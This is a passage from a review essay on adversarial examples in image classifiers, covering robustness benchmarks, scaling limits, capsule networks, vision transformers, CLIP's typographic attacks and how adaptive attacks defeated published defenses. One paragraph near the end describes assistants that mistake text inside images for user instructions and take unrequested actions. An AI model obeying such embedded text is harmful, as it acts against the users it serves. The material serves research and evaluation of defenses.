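RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and corrects a score when someone finds an attack that does better. Its list and one later result give this history for CIFAR-10:

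| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | Additional photographs without human labels |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | A larger network and careful tuning, with additional photographs |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | New ways of combining training pictures |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 93.3% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
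| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 300 million synthetic pictures and more computing power |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 95.8% | A vision transformer and much longer training |

Schmidt and colleagues were right that data mattered. In 2020, WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.1 percent robust accuracy when adversarially trained on the original CIFAR-10 pictures alone, and 65.9 percent when trained with additional photographs. It has 267 million parameters, more than Bubeck and Sellke's rough figure for CIFAR-10, so a shortage of parameters can't have held it at 57.1 percent. Size helped more once there was extra data. A much smaller WideResNet trained with additional photographs reached 62.8 percent, about three points less than the large one.

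The synthetic pictures are harder to reconcile with the theory. Diffusion models generated them, and the ones behind the 2023 record came from a model trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures. WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.7 percent with synthetic pictures, well above the 65.9 percent it had reached earlier with real ones. The training recipes had also improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic pictures, but the original 50,000 pictures evidently contained more usable information than earlier methods had extracted. Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit holds for clouds of random noise, whereas photographs have far more structure, some of which a generator can learn.

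In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic data more directly in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer adversarially trained on only the original pictures kept 56.9 percent accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 73.8 percent when nine in ten of its training pictures were synthetic. The change of architecture mattered less, because with the usual length of training their smaller transformer beat the 2023 WideResNet by only 0.6 points. Most of the remaining gain, to 74.97 percent, came from a larger model trained five times as long.

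That appears to be the highest published figure, and recent gains have been small. A 2024 modification of the leading network seemed to raise its score to 75.3 percent, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced it to 73.1 percent, below the unmodified network's score. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trained a classifier to imitate a diffusion model's internal activity as well as learn from the images it generated. This raised robust accuracy on a smaller network from 67.3 to 67.9 percent.

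Robust networks have become more accurate on unaltered pictures as their robust accuracy has risen, but ordinary networks have improved too and are still ahead. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

### Forecasts that erred in opposite directions

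In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems* who leads a research group at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best result on each benchmark by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Three of the benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and Something Something v2 (short videos in which a system has to recognise the action).

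| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four measures to fall short of its forecast. It had not improved at all, since the leaderboard's best entry still dated from March 2021. No network passed 70.4 percent until 2023. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

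The robustness result is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. They missed by less than four points, the outcome was inside their 90 percent range, and the prizes averaged about $20 a question. Their large error was on MATH, where Steinhardt had thought even their numbers were aggressive.

The comparison between MATH and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more informative, and the contrast between them grew. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the second round for MATH and MMLU only. MATH had reached 69.6 percent, against an original forecast of 21 percent for that year. Newer forecasts were more accurate, and the result fell near the middle of the range Steinhardt had published a year earlier. Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) put the MATH figure at 90 percent by June 2024, against an original forecast of 31 percent. Over the same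 two years, the robust accuracy record rose from 66.6 to 73.7 percent.

Much of the progress on MATH came from language models that companies were building for other reasons. In his preregistered reasoning for the second round, Steinhardt expected a larger and better-trained base model to add about 6 points without any work on mathematics. CIFAR-10 robustness got no comparable help, and every recorded gain came from people working on that problem with a method designed for it. The safety researchers whom FAR.AI described as expecting ordinary progress to make models robust were wrong about this benchmark. Mądry and colleagues, who had expected targeted training with larger networks to work, were partly right.

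### A scaling law with a ceiling

How far could the targeted method go with unlimited resources? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula to their loss on attacked test pictures:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. In one version of the formula, $E$ is 0.56 for one of the good generators then available and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

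The formula implied that the previous record-holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and that size and data should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million parameters, using the same amount of computing power. It scored 71.6 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for the larger network. With more computing power, they reached 73.71 percent.

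Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching their estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their record-setting training had used on the order of $10^{21}$. The estimate could easily be wrong, since it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks on one dataset, but it would have to be too high by an enormous factor for scaling alone to be practical. They called for better algorithms and architectures instead.

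Attacks that change what a picture shows help explain the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions, and by the team's criteria 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class. Some of these were unclear, while others looked like something else, such as a picture labelled "horse" that now looked like a different animal. In 39 percent of the 727 pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

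If people would have labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5 percent, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The close match may be partly luck, since one figure is a long extrapolation and the other rests on three raters who knew what the study was about. Still, anyone can check the basic finding by looking at the pictures: a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a picture of 32 by 32 pixels shows.

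So invalid pictures explain part of the missing 26 percent. To fool the network, the attack sometimes had to change the picture into one of another animal. This supports Davis's view that adversarially trained networks rely on much the same features as people, and it favours the narrow reading. But the invalid pictures account for only about a quarter of the failures. With them removed, the network's score rises to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people to 96.5 percent, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

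### Hard photographs, which scale did help with

Larger models and datasets did largely solve a related problem, the misclassification of difficult but unaltered photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 such photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified. Other networks of the time did almost as badly, and one well-known design got about 2 percent right. By 2022 CoCa, a Google model trained on billions of captioned and labelled pictures, classified 90 percent of ImageNet-A correctly without adversarial training.

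In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on fixed collections of difficult inputs, such as ImageNet-A, were strongly correlated with capability, but resistance to attacks computed separately for each model was not. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present gains on benchmarks that closely follow capability as progress in safety, even though those gains would have happened anyway as models became more capable.

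*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with random noise, masks, common corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2 percent on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 percent. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than others trained on far more images. Despite the paper's title, these results belong with those on ImageNet-A, because none of the tests used a model's gradient to look for its weaknesses.

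The difference probably arises because ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs that exploit the weaknesses of a ResNet-50. A better model has fewer of those weaknesses, but it has others. Projected gradient descent searches each new model for inputs that the model gets wrong. A model can therefore improve greatly on a fixed set of hard cases without becoming much safer against a search for new ones, which is the danger at issue in the misalignment reading.

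### A finding that outlasted its models

In a 2022 essay, Steinhardt used adversarial examples to argue that discoveries about neural networks often stay true through large changes in the technology. Researchers found adversarial examples a year after AlexNet. Networks were later pretrained on huge datasets and became able to learn a task from a few examples, yet as far as Steinhardt knew, every neural network still had adversarial examples. Adversarial training was also the main partial remedy for all of them.

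"Every" is too strong if taken literally, because the simple network on the spheres had no adversarial examples once it had unlimited data, though its designers had given it exactly the form that the task required. The claim has held up for networks that learn from photographs. The most robust of these, including the vision transformer, all depend on adversarial training.

Despite this persistence, Steinhardt predicted in the same essay that capable networks will usually generalise sensibly in unfamiliar situations, and that doing what people want is among the fairly small number of simple rules a network might learn from human feedback. Steinhardt did not take the persistence of adversarial examples as a sign that networks learn something alien, but concluded that a plan for making future systems safe has to solve them or work in spite of them. Steinhardt was willing to bet that any solution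 would rely heavily on adversarial training.

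## New architectures: capsule networks, vision transformers and CLIP

Steinhardt would lose his bet on adversarial training if somebody found a network design that resists attack without such training. Looking for one makes sense on the narrow reading. If the errors come from how convolutional networks process images, a network that works differently might not make these errors.

### Capsule networks

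Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought convolutional networks lacked something basic because they don't divide a picture into objects and their parts or represent the angle from which the viewer sees an object. In a 2020 lecture covered in TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI’s greatest achievements* (2020), he took adversarial examples as evidence that these networks use "very different information" than people do. He said he would like to think the lack of viewpoint information was linked to adversarial examples.

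Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, described a network that represents both parts and viewpoint. A capsule is a group of neurons that stands for one thing, such as a wheel. It outputs the probability that the thing is present and a 4-by-4 matrix $M_i$ for its pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the viewer. Multiplying this by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$ gives a prediction, called a vote, for the pose of a larger object $j$ that the part might belong to:

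$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij}$$

$W_{ij}$ describes how the part fits into the whole, such as where a wheel sits on a truck. The truck capsule becomes active only when the votes from several parts agree. If the viewer moves, every pose is multiplied by the same matrix $T$, and each vote becomes $T M_i W_{ij} = T V_{ij}$, so votes that agreed before still agree. A repeated calculation called routing finds the groups of agreeing votes and gives them more weight. This design might also make attacks harder, since an attacker would have to make many parts agree on the wrong object.

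In the first tests, on photographs of toys, the capsule network made 1.8 percent errors, compared with 5.2 percent for a convolutional network with many more parameters. Under attacks using the fast gradient sign method, the capsule network's accuracy never fell below the 20 percent expected from guessing, while the convolutional network's fell well below that. An attack with several smaller steps gave a similar result.

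In one test, however, Hinton and his co-authors made adversarial pictures using a convolutional network, then tried them on the capsule network and on a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. If capsules relied on different information, these pictures should have fooled the capsule network less often. It may have made the same kinds of error as the convolutional networks, but attacks aimed directly at it failed to find them.

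Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how large a change four other attacks needed. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong label needed a smaller change to fool the capsule network than the convolutional network on three of four datasets. On CIFAR-10 the average straight-line distance was 0.23, compared with 0.37 for a convolutional network of the same accuracy. The other attacks gave mixed results, and a single change designed to fool the network on many pictures had to be larger for capsules on every dataset. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are about as easy to fool as convolutional ones.

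Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing was hiding the errors. The repeated steps seemed to make the attacker's gradient a poor guide, so the three researchers left routing out of the calculation and attacked the average of the votes. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy when attacking the final output | Accuracy when attacking the votes |
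|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | – |
| Capsule network, ordinary training | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 43.9% | – |
| Capsule network, adversarial training | 45.5% | 43.7% |

Most of the capsule network's apparent advantage disappeared once the attack was suited to its design. Gu, Wu and Tresp did not attribute the remaining 4.8 percent to the design, because the capsule network had more parameters and a better attack might lower the figure further. With adversarial training, the two designs were almost equal.

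Nicholas Frosst, one of the inventors, had also hoped to catch attacks by having the network redraw each picture from the capsule of the class it had chosen. A redrawing unlike the original would suggest tampering. Synced (2019) reported that Frosst thought this kind of approach could force attackers to produce pictures that resemble the wrong class. When Gu, Wu and Tresp attacked the network and the detector together, using small pictures of clothing, 86.1 percent of attempts fooled the network without setting off the detector. But some of the undetected pictures in tests of this defense did look like the wrong class, so Frosst was partly right.

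The original argument about viewpoint has also weakened. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) found that simple convolutional networks could handle distorted and overlapping digits better than capsule networks, and that routing could be harmful. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites work in which every routing method proposed by then did worse than uniform or random routing.

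### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which don't rely on small filters, seemed more promising. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available ImageNet models. The best transformer kept 59.8 percent accuracy, while no convolutional network kept more than 16.7 percent. The researchers attributed the gap to transformers relying less on fine detail. Adding convolutional layers to a transformer raised its accuracy on unaltered images but made it easier to fool.

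*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that such comparisons were unfair. Researchers had typically compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with about 86 million, and had trained the two differently. Bai's team instead used DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and almost exactly the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy. When attacks could change each pixel value by only 0.001, the transformer was slightly more accurate, at 22.1 percent to the ResNet-50's 17.8 percent. At a limit of 4/255, which is common for ImageNet, both fell to zero.

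Then they trained both networks adversarially:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-50 with the transformer's activation function | 67.4% | 35.5% |

The transformer's whole lead in the first two rows disappeared when the ResNet used the same activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its input. ResNets normally use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that works just as well in a convolutional network. Adversarial training depends on gradients, which change abruptly at ReLU's corner.

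Attacks that cover up to a tenth of the picture with textured patches gave a similar result. DeiT-S kept 47.7 percent accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7 percent. The transformer's training had included pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted into them, which helps a model withstand patches. When the ResNet-50 was also trained on such pictures, it reached 52.4 percent.

Shao and colleagues reasonably compared each design at its best, because a single training recipe may suit one design and handicap another. Bai and colleagues' experiments support this. The ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer, and DeiT-S reached only about 4 percent accuracy under attack until they introduced its heavy alterations of the training images gradually. Comparing finished models helps someone choose one, but it can't show that the transformer design caused the difference.

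In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that a small transformer with basic adversarial training kept 31.8 percent accuracy under attack. Starting from an already accurate network, altering the training pictures more heavily and training for longer raised this to 44.0 percent. Replacing the step that cuts the picture into patches with a few convolutional layers raised it to 48.1 percent. A modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, reached 49.5 percent with the same improvements. The changes to the training recipe and the first layers thus added about 16 points, while the two designs differed by less than 2. The transformer was about 2 points more accurate under kinds of attack that were not used in training either network.

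The small effect of the design fits the results on CIFAR-10 and Go, where changing to a transformer also did little by itself. Transformers did keep one advantage in the fairer comparison, on unusual pictures. DeiT-S, which was similar to the ResNet-50 in size and ordinary accuracy, scored 9.0 points higher on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs, and further tests showed that most of its advantage on such pictures came from the design itself. Like the gains from larger datasets, this advantage did not extend to attacks.

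### CLIP and the handwritten label

CLIP changed the training more than the network, using captions instead of ImageNet labels. A label only names a class, while a caption describes the picture in words that may also fit a photograph, a drawing or a statue. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of captions, such as "a photo of an apple", and picks the one that fits best.

OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP matched a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but beat existing systems on sketches, cartoons and objects in unusual positions. Its researchers offered an explanation in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which described single units in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the word "spider" in a picture and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. A network with such units has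 a good chance of recognising a drawing of something it has mostly seen in photographs.

The same units made CLIP easy to fool. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested attacking it with text. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that these typographic attacks worked, even with handwritten notes in ordinary photographs. When someone stuck a note saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a dog that was classified as a pizza in the same way. Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a unit for money, and CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP scored a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times as 95.5 percent iPod and 0.2 percent meerkat.

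### An old defect or a new one?

An ordinary ImageNet classifier is unlikely to respond to the meaning of a note on an apple, because its training never connects written words with the objects they name. CLIP's error depends on its ability to read, which earlier classifiers lacked. The error also differs from the one caused by the altered panda, because the note is in plain view and the attacker can write it by hand without computing a gradient. The closest parallel is Jia and Liang's added sentence about Jeff Dean.

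CLIP probably learned to read text in images because a word that appears in a photograph often names what the photograph shows, which helps to match pictures with captions. This makes reading the text a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. Attackers can also still fool CLIP, like earlier models, with changes too small to see.

It is debatable whether CLIP perceives anything wrongly here. The picture contains the word "iPod", and CLIP reads it correctly. But the only labels on offer are "apple" and "iPod", when the best description is "an apple with a note saying iPod". Users soon found that better-worded captions prevented many of these errors, which suggests that CLIP had detected the apple too. People have a mild form of the same trouble. They are slower to name the colour of ink when the word spells a different colour, as the psychologist J. R. Stroop described in 1935.

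This error partly supports the narrow reading, because it has an understandable cause, which OpenAI traced to CLIP's ability to connect pictures with words, and because rewording the captions helps. But a better model gained this weakness by learning to do more, which would be unexpected on the narrow reading. Someone listing the known flaws of image classifiers in 2020 would have had no reason to include being misled by handwriting. That fits the misalignment reading, on which unintended features will keep turning up in new forms. By Christiano's distinction, though, the failure is still benign.

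### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, described their design as a "step towards aligning" machine vision with human vision. They thought classifiers and people differ because a classifier learns from single sharp pictures, while a person sees an object through constantly moving eyes and with varying blur. Their network therefore receives several copies of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, the copies are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour.

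The design also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the earlier layers still contain mostly dog-like features. They attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose five layers each score "dog" at 5 and "car" at 0, and an attacker raises one layer's "car" score to 50. The average is then 10 for "car" and 5 for "dog", so one corrupted layer decides the result. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then uses something like the third-highest score for each class, which here favors "dog". The researchers described this as a defense against Goodhart's law.

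They reported about 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78 and 51 percent, which would have been records. When they altered blank images to raise the score for a class, they got recognisable pictures of that class instead of noise. From this they proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also be robust.

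In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, using perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
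| The same, using a copy of the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise and shifts | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack gave final figures of 10.9 and 13.6 percent. The random noise and CrossMax had made the gradient unreliable, much as routing had in capsule networks. In both cases the attackers avoided the problem by leaving out the step that caused it. The CIFAR-10 figure starts at 61.8 percent instead of 72 because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models. For the same reason, nobody has tested the 78 percent claim in this way.

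The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack also had a bug, which allowed changes larger than the budget. Fort found it, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Some of the successful attacks made changes that looked meaningful, such as making a cat look more like a dog, but the network still had little robustness. Meaningful-looking changes are therefore poor evidence that a model will resist attack.

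Fort worked on the problem partly because he saw adversarial examples in vision as a "baby version" of AI alignment. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so they use examples to teach a machine the skill. The machine's labels then match theirs on almost every picture. The exceptions are too rare to find by chance, but numerous enough that a search finds one close to nearly any picture. Fort expects the same pattern when people try to teach machines their values. Vision is an easier problem with clear benchmarks, and Fort argued that researchers will have to solve it on the way to solving alignment.

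The experiments on images and Go support the first half of the argument well. The claim that alignment has to wait until the vision problem is solved is weaker. If Christiano is right that a system can avoid catastrophe by keeping a wide margin, it doesn't need to label every altered image correctly. Fort also understated the value of adversarial training when he dismissed it as patching errors one at a time, since the trained networks also resist attacks on images they have never seen. His own alternative did far worse against an attack suited to it.

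### Pictures given to chat assistants

The multi-resolution idea worked better as an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built image changes out of several resolutions and tested them against open models. The resulting pictures also misled large models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4. In 2025 and 2026, such attacks could still transfer to commercial models whose weights the attacker couldn't see. Success varied widely with the model and the task, and the field has no long-running benchmark for these models like the one for CIFAR-10.

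Text in images has become the more practical concern. AI assistants now read screenshots, documents and web pages, and may mistake text in an image for the user's instructions. Developers train and filter against this, but in tests such text has still led assistants to take actions their users never requested. The note on the apple could only produce a wrong label, because CLIP could not take actions.

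## The 2018 test of nine published defenses

Capsule networks and the multi-resolution ensemble both looked robust because part of the design gave attackers a misleading gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same problem in seven of nine defenses just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

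Researchers call the problem gradient masking. If the designer adds a step that makes the gradient zero, random or wrong, an attack that follows the gradient stalls, even though the model still misclassifies some pictures altered within the permitted limit.

### Defensive distillation

An early case was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. The method changes how a classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

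$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature $T$, such as 100, then trained a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They ran the second network at the normal temperature of 1.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attack had failed. To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, a network has to learn raw scores about 100 times as large as usual. At a temperature of 1, those scores produce extreme probabilities. If the right class's score normally exceeds a rival's by 5, the rival gets a probability of about 0.7 percent. If the gap is 500, the rival gets about $10^{-217}$, which a computer using the standard number format rounds to zero. The gradient of that probability also becomes zero, so the attacker can't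 use it to work out how to change the input.

Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by 100 before computing the gradient and made two other minor changes. The attack's success rate on handwritten digits then rose from 0.45 percent to 96.4 percent against a distilled network. It was 86 percent against an ordinary network, although they had tuned the attack for distilled ones. Distillation had apparently hidden the errors without removing any. Three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

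### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. An attacker who knew the detector could evade all ten. Against such an attacker, five gave no protection, three gave very little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

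One of the detectors was a second network trained to tell altered digits from ordinary ones, and it was 98 percent accurate. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh class for altered digits, then attacked that function. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense, as this one was, is called an adaptive attack.

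Combining several defenses did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that adaptive attacks beat the combinations by making small changes to the input, and that the combinations were not significantly harder to beat than their separate parts.

### Choosing the nine and finding their gradients

Athalye and colleagues took their nine defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker who knows the network's design and weights. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without that knowledge. One of the nine was a method for detecting altered pictures, which its authors had not proposed as a defense. Because a rule decided which papers to test, the result is better evidence about the field than a list of failures chosen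 by critics. Each attack stayed within the limits that the defense's designers had set.

They sorted the masked gradients into three forms:

| Form | What spoils the gradient | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the picture or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
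| Vanishing or exploding | A long repeated calculation | Approximate the calculation, or search over different variables |

Thermometer encoding, for example, produces a shattered gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its answer, but computed the gradient using a smooth version of the encoding. For defenses that clean up a picture by compressing it, they computed the gradient as if compression had left the picture unchanged. This approximation is crude, but over many steps it was accurate enough for the attacks to work.

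Another defense resized and padded each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw might not help with the next. The attacker can aim at the average answer instead, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is the random transformation and $f$ is the classifier. The designers had called an attack over so many random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging ten draws at each step was enough to defeat a different defense, which switched off units of the network at random.

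PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use an image generator to replace each picture with a similar but more typical one. This takes many steps, and the gradient through all of them is useless to an attacker. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, so they tried only pictures the generator could produce. Some of these were adversarial examples, so even a perfect version of the defense would fail. The actual defense reproduced those pictures imperfectly, and the changes happened to spoil the attack. A different attack on the actual defense succeeded 45 percent of the time.

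| Defense | Pictures | Claimed accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Detection by a statistical measure | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Switching off units at random | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
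| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

A dash means that Athalye and colleagues quoted no comparable claim. The rows are not a ranking, because the images and the permitted changes differ. For instance, cascade adversarial training was tested against changes only half as large as those used on the other CIFAR-10 defenses.

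### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspicious: one large step works better than many small ones; an attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can; some attacks fail even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could replace the picture entirely; random guessing finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss; and allowing a larger change doesn't make attacks succeed more often.

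Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs in its designers' own tests. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80 percent accuracy against an attack that used its weights, but only 67 percent against pictures made to fool a different network. Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 80 percent to 30, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

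Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can show none of the five signs and still be masking its gradient. Athalye and colleagues had already warned of this.

### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training does not change the network's design or add a step that would spoil the gradient. It also depends on a good gradient, because the program uses it to find strong adversarial examples throughout training. Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five signs. Their claim was modest, an accuracy below 50 percent on attacked pictures, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower that figure.

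They noted that researchers had found the method hard to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against one kind of small change gave only limited protection against others.

The narrow reading had made a quick repair seem plausible, and these results removed much of the apparent evidence for one. Cleaning the picture, adding randomness and re-encoding the pixels all leave the network relying on what it had already learned, whereas the two defenses that survived change what it learns. That fits the later finding by Ilyas and colleagues that many of the errors come from useful but fragile features, although the 2018 test didn't examine features directly.

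### Measuring the attack instead of the model

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at almost the same time. They were concerned with settings where even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable, and they separated the quantity a tester wants to know from the one that a test measures. The tester wants $L(\theta)$, the average loss under the worst permitted changes, which is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimize. In practice, the tester runs some attack $f$ and measures the loss on the pictures it finds:

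$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct label. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, $L - \hat{L}$, the model's obscurity to that attack. It can't be negative, because no attack finds anything worse than the worst case. Suppose a model has an adversarial example within the budget for 60 percent of test pictures, and the attack finds one in six of them. The published accuracy under attack will be 90 percent, while the true figure is 40. Testing more pictures corrects the chance errors that make an ordinary accuracy score too high or too low, but it won't correct this error, because the attack will still miss the same proportion of failures. A designer can raise the score either by removing failures or by making them harder for that attack to find, and readers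 can't tell which from the score alone.

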